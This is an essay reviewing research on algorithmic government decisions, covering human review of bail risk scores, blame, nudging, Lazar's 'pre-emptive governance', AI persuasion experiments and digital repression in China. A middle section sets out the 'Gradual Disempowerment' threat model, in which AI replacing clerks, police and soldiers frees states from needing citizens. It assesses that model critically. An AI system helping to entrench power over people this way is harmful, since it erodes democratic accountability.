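American courts provide the best evidence on officials who make real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing can release a defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses the defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from a trial that randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendation.

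| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In the trial's own data, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time without seeing them, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give that figure as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement was not due to deference. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge still chose a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases.

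Finding out whether the tool improved decisions is harder, because nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under the other decision. Randomisation solves this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge hears 100 cases without the tool and 100 with it, and that *X* people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the tool, 70 people get a signature bond and 60 of them stay out of trouble. The judge has been too lenient with 10 people and too strict with *X* − 60, for a total of *X* − 50 mistakes. With the tool, 75 people get a signature bond and 63 of them stay out of trouble, so the total is 12 + (*X* − 63), or *X* − 51. The tool has therefore prevented one mistake, whatever *X* is.

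In the real trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data, had found hints that the recommendations led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the lack of effect holds across gender and race. On balance, the judge was right to overrule the tool. Following it every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have committed no crime.

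Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), a study of bail decisions elsewhere in the United States. Cases went to judges at random, so the researchers could compare the judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. In the 2023 working paper, 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 90 per cent did worse. Most of the 90 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

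The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases combined aggravating circumstances with violent charges. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that did little to predict how someone would behave. Only about six of the study's 62 judges were in the better group, so this is only weak evidence of what makes a good reviewer.

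Some officials barely react to a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no rule tied their decision to the score. This is reassuring where scores are arbitrary, but a score that hardly affects decisions is also of little use.

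### Why some reviewers defer and others override

Part of the conflict comes from treating agreement as a sign of deference. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 per cent of the time. We can't tell how much of that agreement the tool caused without knowing what the officials would have decided alone, which the Dane County trial measured. The agreement looks more like rubber-stamping because only 18 per cent of the prisoners rated as high risk went on to reoffend, but that group may still be riskier than everybody else, in which case the label is not wrong.

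A more basic explanation is that reviewers help when they know something relevant that the software does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish these facts from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. Either can lead to an override, and an official count of overrides does not show which did. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no additional facts, so they could mostly add noise. By contrast, Lee and colleagues describe research on American child welfare hotlines in which staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

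Extra knowledge doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Lee and colleagues report that after Kentucky began using a risk score to set a default bail decision, judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, judges were lenient to young offenders whom a sentencing tool rated high risk, and they used its scores less over time. Many people would defend that leniency, but because of it the tool did not bring the gains in public safety its designers had expected.

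An official may also see that the software is wrong and let the result stand. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model overrides as a limited budget, because each one may use up a scarce place or attract a manager's attention. The official should override only if the gain now at least equals the expected value of saving the override. Suppose two decisions remain and one override is left. If the default is the best choice half the time, and overriding it would otherwise gain 10 points of welfare on average (an invented figure), saving the override is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. An official following this rule would leave a mistake uncorrected if fixing it would gain only 4 points.

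The same researchers examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a service when places in it had just come free. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing could explain that. The "default" was a rule the researchers inferred from past decisions, not software that anyone had to follow. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about low override figures, which may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than accurate software. Avola's caseworkers face a similar obstacle because they must justify each departure in writing.

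The studies of judges, caseworkers and admissions officers all concern scores or simple recommendations. A language model can draft the whole decision, including the reasons. Written reasons might reveal a mistake that a number would hide, such as a reference to a job the claimant never had. But an official who receives a fluent draft may stop reading the file, which is where the relevant extra facts are. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model made worse bail decisions than the judge. Newer models may well do better, but a more accurate model might give reviewers less practice at finding errors.

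### When the reviewer makes a bad system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies, Green argues more broadly that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Requiring a reviewer can therefore make matters worse, he argues, because a government can defend an otherwise indefensible system by saying that a human makes the final decision. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who signed off on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

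Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives some support to the point about legitimacy. Participants could take advice from the model or from another person. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not change its predictions, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could. Being able to change the predictions also made them more confident in the ones they submitted, although those were less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether human review also makes algorithms more attractive to ministers or claimants.

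Green is somewhat more pessimistic about reviewers than the evidence warrants. The Dane County judge improved on the tool, and the hotline staff resisted bad scores. A reviewer can also be useful without raising average accuracy, because a tribunal or a claimant has a person to question. A rule against relying on human reviewers would not have helped older Australians whose home care assessors could not override the software.

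His remedy doesn't depend on the pessimism. He wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works, before a democratically accountable body approves it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of on people later refused a benefit.

The experiments suggest that such evidence should cover whether reviewers have information that the software did not use, and enough time to consider it. An official who clears 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, which home care delegates lacked, and must be able to use it without harming their own position. Agudo and colleagues also list skill, experience and motivation.

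An agency could measure all this fairly cheaply by adding test files that contain known mistakes to the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If officials catch only 15 of 100 planted errors, the agency should not describe their review as a safeguard.

### Whom citizens blame

Politicians might automate unpopular decisions partly to escape blame for them. Laboratory evidence shows that delegating a decision to another person can shift blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or hand the choice to somebody else. When the other person chose the unfair division, the people who lost out directed much of their punishment at that person instead of the one who had delegated.

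An algorithm may not work as a scapegoat in the same way. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), with two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples. Respondents read about a judge who received advice from an algorithm or another source and either followed or rejected it. They did not blame the judge significantly less for agreeing with the algorithm, or significantly more for departing from it. Blame also did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources. But respondents blamed the judge more when they thought the judge had abdicated responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

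This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which following a computer's advice automatically protects a person from blame. But the respondents could see who had decided and what the advice had been. Judges are also unusually easy to blame, because people expect them to decide for themselves. Voters in a welfare scandal have to work out whether to blame the minister, an earlier minister who bought the system, the agency or the supplier. An experiment closer to that case would describe a wrongful debt, vary whether a clerk or a program had calculated it, and ask how much respondents blame the minister.

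Other experiments test when people trust automated decisions. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) used two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person received an explanation of the decision. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and they also partly increased trust in the human official. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, so an agency cannot assume that explaining its decisions will make people trust it.

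Trust is also an awkward measure of accountability, because a claimant who trusts a wrong decision won't appeal. A useful explanation should make people more likely to challenge wrong decisions and less likely to challenge correct ones. Suppose that without reasons, 10 of every 100 people appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. If clear reasons raised this to 30 among the wrongly refused and lowered it to 5 among the correctly refused, contestability would improve, even if average trust stayed the same. A soothing explanation that reduced both figures to 5 would look like a success in a survey on trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, say behavioural researchers should study citizens' responses to algorithmic decisions, and the decision to appeal seems a good one to study first.

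### From a questionnaire to an election

Laboratory studies of reviewers probably misjudge real officials in two opposite ways. Participants are paid to concentrate on a handful of cases, while a benefits officer may have a full caseload and a target to meet. On the other hand, most participants have no professional experience. Agudo and colleagues justify using members of the public by citing research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but results from Dutch civil servants and the US Military Academy suggest they don't always. The field studies avoid both problems, but they mostly cover officials with high status and considerable independence. Someone on a short contract who processes benefit claims may find it much harder to disagree with the software.

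The gap is wider for voters. A survey respondent reads in one paragraph that an official made a mistake and that an algorithm was involved, but a real voter may never hear about it and has only one vote to cast on everything the government has done. Mark Rutte's party won the election that followed the childcare benefits affair, while the government that had run Robodebt lost office in 2022. Many other issues were at stake in both elections, so neither result shows how much voters blamed anyone for the software.

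Researchers could get closer by using real elections. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan showed how in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). Brazil's federal government audited the spending of municipalities chosen by lottery, and published some of the reports before the 2004 local elections and others afterwards. Mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse if the report came out before the vote, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. If a government audited municipalities' benefit decisions by the same kind of lottery, researchers could compare how voters treated mayors when clerks had made the errors and when software had.

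## Theories of control without force

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair both relied on state force to collect the money. According to several theories, a state could need less force if it arranged surroundings so that people complied, or at least didn't resist. These theories are mostly conceptual, so they explain how such control might work but not how common it is.

### Tocqueville's mild despotism

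In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville described a state that controls people mostly without force. He contrasted it with the rule of the Roman emperors, whose tyranny was violent but fell on few people and left most of daily life alone. He thought a modern democracy was more likely to produce guardians than tyrants. These guardians would provide for people's security and pleasures, manage their main concerns and cover society with small, uniform rules. People under such a power would be "seldom forced" to act but "constantly restrained from acting".

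Tocqueville thought that control without force could exist alongside elections, because citizens would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. He argued that small restraints would recur every day, none of them worth a rebellion, and that people would gradually lose the habit of using their own judgement until they could no longer choose their rulers well. This is a psychological conjecture, which he supported with observation and argument rather than systematic evidence. He thought an elected guardian was far better than an unelected one, but he expected that the nation would eventually either create freer institutions or submit to a single master.

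Tocqueville's remedies were private associations, a free press, strong courts and formal procedures, which he valued because they slow the ruler down. He noted that courts act only when somebody complains, so part of his remedy depends on complaints, as "fire alarm" oversight by modern legislatures does. His mild despotism also relies on rules that people could break, and the state would presumably punish those who did. Later writers asked what happens when a rule works without punishment.

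### Rules that software enforces

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave an early answer. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) began with the Tsar's internal passports, which determined where Russians could go and with whom they could associate. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) distinguished four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens to punish people after they act, while architecture can stop them from acting, as a wall stops someone from looking into a room. Software does the same on the internet, for example when a website requires a password to keep intruders out.

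How a rule is implemented matters as much as the rule itself. In a 2000 essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig compared two ways for a website to admit only adults. One certificate could confirm only that a visitor is an adult, while another could also reveal her name, address and profession. Both enforce the same age limit, but only the first protects her privacy. Somebody will make this choice even if the government doesn't, so Lessig wanted citizens to have a say in it.

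Other legal scholars dispute parts of Lessig's account. In *Demystifying Lessig*, Mayer-Schonberger (2008) argues that Lessig's emphasis on market choices leads him to look at outcomes more than process. This matters for accountability because an identical age check could come from a public vote or from one engineer's preference. In *Regulation by Software*, James Grimmelmann rejects the idea that software is a kind of physical architecture. The two differ in at least one large practical way, since a programmer can change a rule for everybody overnight without the builders a council needs to move a wall.

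Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for designing things so that people cannot break a rule. One of his examples is a golf club whose members drive their carts over the greens. The club could appeal to their manners, fine them, or fit the carts with a device that stops them before they reach the greens. Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives the example of Meta's virtual world, where the company made it impossible for an avatar to enter another's personal space instead of forbidding users to grope one another's avatars.

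As Lazar notes, Brownsword saw that a society run this way would have no room for conscientious objection. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama, and her arrest led to a boycott. If each seat had unlocked only for passengers of the permitted race, she would have had no order to disobey. Black passengers could still have boycotted the buses, though, so blocking one form of resistance doesn't remove the others.

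The legal scholar Karen Yeung writes about steering that leaves people a choice. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or greatly changing their cost. An employer might enrol all its workers in a pension unless they opt out. Yeung's "hypernudge" is a nudge that uses data about each person and keeps adjusting to how they respond. A benefits website might detect that one claimant gives up on long forms and another reacts to warnings about penalties, then show them different pages. A journalist checking the site would see only the version meant for her.

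### Lazar's city without disobedience

Lazar calls these techniques "pre-emptive governance". He focuses mainly on what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, which connect people and can change how they interact. A human go-between, such as a matchmaker, can adapt to each client but serves few people, while a law applies to millions but is slow to change. Software can adapt to each person and still reach billions, and the people who control it can change it at will.

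Lazar imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives in a virtual world and assault, theft and forbidden speech are impossible. It needs no police, because nobody can disobey. Its residents could still reasonably ask what gave the designers the right to decide which actions to allow. Lazar concludes that philosophers shouldn't treat authority as only a right to coerce people or make laws. The example supports this conclusion well, but it isn't a forecast, because he says that real software is too insecure for such perfect control and that governing through it still depends heavily on coercion.

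His most useful point for accountability is that law has two "accidental virtues". A law that relies on voluntary obedience has to be public, because people cannot follow a rule they don't know about. People can also disobey it openly and ask others to join them. A software barrier can work even if people don't know the rule and cannot openly disobey it, so a well-meaning government could lose these benefits without deciding to keep its rules secret.

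Lazar's account excludes government programs that only analyse data for an official, such as those that produce the risk scores American judges see. He asks whether algorithmic power serves justified ends, follows fair procedures and has democratic authorisation. He doesn't want to abolish it, since somebody has to stop users from abusing one another.

### Being unfree when nobody interferes

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to explain what might be wrong with a system that treats everybody well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes. The master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to stay in his favour. Pettit calls this domination, the power to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices.

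Suppose a welfare agency pays a woman correctly every month but could change its program tomorrow without telling her or giving her any way to object. She has lost nothing so far, but her income depends on the agency's goodwill. On Pettit's account, her position improves if she can challenge a change and voters can replace the people responsible. The ability to challenge decisions can therefore matter even to people who never appeal. Pettit doesn't regard all interference as domination, because a government may tax people without dominating them if they have enough control over how it does so.

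Lazar is not persuaded that freedom requires making interference impossible. He considers this neither achievable nor desirable, and would instead aim to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks the concept of domination combines concerns about liberty, equality and collective self-government that are clearer when kept apart. Another limitation is that domination doesn't show that steering works, since the woman may be at the agency's mercy and still protest against it every weekend.

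### Five mechanisms and three uses of force

Rulers use force to make people do things, such as pay taxes or serve in the army. They also use it to deter acts they dislike and to remove rivals by jailing, exiling or killing them. Arranging people's surroundings could replace some of this force in at least five ways.

A government can make an act impossible, as when employers deduct income tax before workers receive their wages. It can make an act slow or difficult, for instance by requiring the kind of paperwork that drove people off benefits in Indiana. It can influence what people see, perhaps by making a search engine rank news of a protest last. It can act before opposition forms, say by using complaint data to find the best-organised critics of a benefit cut and quietly restoring their payments. Or it can stop needing people's cooperation, as when software replaces clerks who might have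 gone on strike.

| Mechanism | Compel | Deter | Remove rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an act impossible | Sometimes, by taking money at source | Yes, within the system | Partly, by shutting them out of services |
| Making an act costly | Partly, if compliance is the easiest option | Partly | No, but they may find it harder to organise |
| Steering what people see | Weakly | Partly, if people don't learn of an alternative | Partly, by shrinking their audience |
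| Acting before opposition forms | No | Partly, by removing the motive or the chance | Partly, before they gain followers |
| No longer needing cooperation | Makes some compulsion unnecessary | Makes some strikes and refusals harmless | No, but they lose leverage |

These are judgements about what each mechanism could plausibly do, not measured effects. Deterrence seems the easiest function to replace, because people can fail to act for many reasons besides fear. Removing rivals is the hardest, because an opponent with loyal followers can look for another route when a website shuts her out, and a government determined to stop her may still need the police.

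*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes how opposition can fail to form even when nobody tries to prevent it. American lenders once used broad categories such as race and marital status, and refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Anyone with a map could see the pattern, and the residents shared a grievance. Credit scores replaced this with a separate number for each applicant, which made collective action harder. People cannot contest a category they don't know exists. But the older system was openly discriminatory, so the change was not simply a loss for borrowers.

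### When a state can do without its citizens

Automation might also weaken accountability by ending the state's need for people's cooperation. Unlike the other mechanisms, this doesn't require the government to influence anybody's behaviour. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states depend on them. Governments have needed workers to pay taxes, clerks to run offices and soldiers to fight, so they have had reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse an order or let somebody overthrow him.

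The chance of refusal matters most when an order requires many people. Suppose a ruler wants to use tax records secretly against his opponents and needs 100 officials, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the plan. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If software reduces the number of officials to 10, the chance that nobody leaks it rises to about 82 per cent. The example assumes that officials act independently, but real officials influence one another, so a refusal might encourage others to refuse and a punishment might deter them. It also assumes that the software leaves no trace that an auditor could find.

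Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a *rentier state*, one funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government might similarly fund itself by taxing AI profits. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, and help the state predict and prevent unrest. Parliament and elections might remain, while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law was.

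Automation could weaken democratic accountability without a tyrant planning it, because governments might automate to save money, keep up with rival countries or avoid corrupt officials. Redistribution could protect people's incomes but deepen their dependence on the state, because citizens who live on state payments have no taxes to withhold.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| States have depended on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers | Well supported by history |
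| This dependence made states more responsive | Argued from historical research, but hard to separate from other causes |
| States that need less tax from citizens answer to them less | Argued from rentier states |
| AI will replace most of the people whom states depend on | Conjecture about future technology |
| Governments will then neglect citizens' interests | Conjecture, partly by analogy with rentier states |
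| Citizens will be unable to reverse this | Conjecture |

Kulveit and colleagues qualify most of the later steps with "might" and "could", so the paper presents a possible future rather than a finding. The rentier comparison is also weaker for established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because politicians court them for their votes even though they pay relatively little tax on wages and don't serve in the army. This suggests that legal rights can protect people whom the economy no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because other people, including clerks and soldiers, would resist a government that ignored an election. The disagreement is largely about whether democratic rules can survive without many people who can defend them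 by refusing to work or obey, and no country has yet automated enough of its state to test this.

### Force behind the barrier

A sceptic can object that controlling people through their surroundings only hides the force. Workers cannot easily avoid income tax deducted from their wages, but employers send it to the government because the law penalises them if they don't. A locked website needs someone to protect its servers, and a person who breaks in may go to prison. If every barrier depends on the police, the state has not replaced force.

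This refutes the claim that a state could do without force altogether. But a tax office that once had to threaten a million workers may now need to threaten only 50,000 employers, and the workers may hardly notice. A government can also keep force in the background without ever coercing courts, editors or voters. One can still defend the narrower claim that design can reduce how much force a state needs and how many people see it.

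People also find ways around designs. Farrell and Fourcade cite *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), in which James Scott described how poor villagers in Malaysia resisted richer ones through foot-dragging, petty theft and false compliance. Australian home care assessors could describe a person's difficulties generously to get a better result. Lazar accepts that hackers may always escape some controls, but replies that this won't help most people, who need the same service as everyone else. A claimant who gets paid by giving misleading answers on a form also leaves the rule in place for the next person. Lazar's reply is less convincing when evasion is widespread, because a government may have to change a rule that nearly everybody evades.

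### Defaults that voters can see

In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and Thaler make a strong case that steering people's choices need not be sinister. They point out that some arrangement is unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to put either the fruit or the cake first, and a pension scheme needs a rule for workers who never fill in the form. They favour the arrangement that leaves people better off by their own standards, as long as it is easy to choose differently. They also borrow a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which says that a government should not adopt a nudge it couldn't defend openly. Voters can know about a default, approve of it and later change their minds.

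This is a good defence of a pension default. It doesn't justify every arrangement, because having to put something first on a menu doesn't justify putting cake first. The publicity principle is harder to apply to Yeung's hypernudge. A minister could announce in general terms that a website personalises its pages, but voters could not judge thousands of changing versions. Tocqueville would add that people can freely elect a guardian and still lose the habit of governing themselves. But he offers no way to tell voters who have lost that habit from voters who simply like the default.

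The concept of control can also become so broad that no evidence could count against it. Lazar allows that language and social norms may have a kind of intermediary power too. *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government* (Crawford 2024), an essay for the conservative Heritage Foundation, applies Tocqueville's warning to social media, whose users complain about a habit that nobody forces on them. That may be a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that a government has found a way to control people without police.

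A narrower, testable claim would cover only cases where an identifiable person or agency arranged the surroundings for a purpose, people would have behaved differently under another workable arrangement, and the state would otherwise have used force or threats. A speed hump meets all three conditions, since it slows drivers whom the police would otherwise have to fine. It is also fairly easy to hold somebody accountable for it, because every driver can see it, it treats them all alike, and residents can ask the council to remove it. A benefits website that quietly gives each claimant a different obstacle might be just as effective, but accountability would be harder because claimants wouldn't know what to ask the council to change.

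## Evidence on whether steering replaces force

Steering can replace force only if it changes the behaviour of enough people. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of trials, mostly on uncontroversial matters such as saving for a pension or paying a bill. It is harder to find out whether a state that steers people then uses less force, and nearly all the evidence comes from dictatorships.

### How far a nudge moves people

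*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. These included every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. The average in the government trials was 1.4 points, an 8 per cent increase, which implies a typical rise from about 17.5 per cent of people to about 19 per cent.

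DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication. If a nudge really adds 1 point, twenty small studies might, by luck, find anything from −8 to +10. If journals publish only the three most impressive results, readers will think the nudge adds about 9. The nudge units' records also include the failures. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges, partly because governments sent letters where academics could speak to people in person.

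A dispute over a larger collection of studies concerned the same problem. According to the research methods blog Data Colada, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. The statistic *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, so at 0.43 the average person who got a nudge would do more of the desired thing than about 67 per cent of people who didn't. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for missing studies and got 0.04, which would put that person ahead of about 52 per cent. Another team's corrected estimate was roughly zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026).

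Data Colada objected that such an average means little because it mixes very different interventions. Maier and colleagues had partly conceded this in their letter, writing that "some nudges might be effective" even where the average is not (quoted in PsyPost, 2022). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similarly bleak result for climate measures, although their team shares a member with Maier's. The government trials are a better guide than any of these corrections because nobody had to guess what missing studies had found, and they show a small but nonzero effect.

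Letters and reminders are also among the weakest tools a government has. Changing what happens to people who do nothing can have a much larger effect. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment raised the share of new workers in one American company's pension plan by more than 30 percentage points. Obstacles can also have a large effect. Indiana's new renewal procedures cut enrolment in food assistance by 15 per cent within a year.

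### Persuasion by a language model

Yeung's hypernudge, which adapts to each person, should in theory work better than a standard letter, but trials of personalisation conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two in its review of earlier experiments. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation added little and that packing a reply with facts mattered more. Neither result settles what a system might achieve if it kept adjusting to the same person for years.

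*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, even though they could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

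The AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it can produce information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. Both a government and its opponents could buy that speed.

The experiments mainly show that the AI was more persuasive than other persuaders, so we can't infer from them how many committed critics of a government would change their minds. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, while a critic who distrusts the government can simply end it.

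### Moving a choice and stopping an opponent

A gain of 1.4 percentage points is useful to a tax office that writes to a million people, because 14,000 more of them pay. The same kind of effect is much less useful against organised opposition. If 5,000 people plan to march on a ministry and a message keeps 8 per cent of them at home, 4,600 will still turn up. People who plan to march are also the least likely to be swayed by a message, since they have already decided that the cause is worth some trouble.

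Averages can mislead in the other direction as well. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot alone, a second will join if one other person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on, so everybody ends up rioting. If the second person instead needs to see two rioters, only the first person riots, though the crowd's average willingness has hardly changed.

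So a government might stop a protest by influencing very few people, if it knew which ones. It might learn this through surveillance, but not by sending a mass letter. But once officials know who the organiser is, they can use that information to arrest her instead of steering her.

### Dictators who kill fewer people

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent autocrats survive by convincing citizens that they govern well. Open terror would damage that image, so these rulers manage the news, hold elections that they can falsify if necessary, and hide any violence they use. To test whether violence had declined, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They drew on more than 950 sources, including human rights reports and truth commissions.

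| Share of dictators with | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The decline is large, and a drop in civil wars doesn't explain it. When Guriev and Treisman left out leaders who had fought a civil war and compared only those who served ten years or less, the share with more than ten killings a year fell from 61 per cent for the 1970s group to 17 per cent for the 2000s group. The true fall may be even larger, because human rights groups now report abuses more thoroughly.

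In some of the cases, governments came close to controlling people through their surroundings. Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for three decades, recalled that when students occupied their schools, he cordoned off the area, cut the water and electricity, told the parents that dysentery was going to spread, and waited until the students left. Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, rejected an aide's suggestion of death threats against a television magnate. He took away the man's citizenship instead, so that the magnate would lose control of his station under the limits on foreign ownership. Both men still relied on state power, and Lee needed people to hold the cordon.

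The data can't show that managed information caused the decline. Guriev and Treisman also point to rising education, the human rights movement and the end of the Cold War. Their measures count killings and prisoners, so they mostly miss milder coercion, such as firing people or denying them travel documents. Rulers can also return to open force. Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the failed 2016 coup. Russia, one of the main examples of the new style, detained thousands in 2022 for protesting its invasion of Ukraine.

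### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether digital tools reduce protest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with 28,023 procurement contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition technology. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, its purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or by more than 0.3 according to a second method. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure. If police buy it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests.

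Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. Some conditions make people more likely to gather when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country, and a program chose the weather variables that best predicted this. The same favourable weather produced less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition technology. One standard deviation more of it weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought four extra incidents brought three. Where police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was over half, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

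Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals had an effect about a fifth as large, which was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the main result arises simply because well-run local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The main result is only moderately strong, because in two of the four versions of the analysis it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

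Police departments that bought facial recognition technology hired fewer officers the following year, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs. This is some evidence of software replacing the people who apply force. But Beraja and colleagues counted incidents of unrest, not arrests, so we can't tell whether people stayed at home by choice or because the police had detained the organisers. The researchers describe facial recognition as one component of China's "coercive capacity" and don't claim that it is the main reason for the country's stability.

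### More arrests and less welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu did measure arrests. Xu argues that dictators struggle to identify radicals because people who hate the government have good reason to hide it. A ruler who can't find the radicals has to keep everyone else content, for instance with better welfare, so that the radicals have nobody to march with. When surveillance lets the ruler identify radicals, detaining them costs less than pleasing everybody.

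Xu could test this because Chinese counties completed the Golden Shield Project at different times. The first phase linked population records to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him. The second phase added street cameras.

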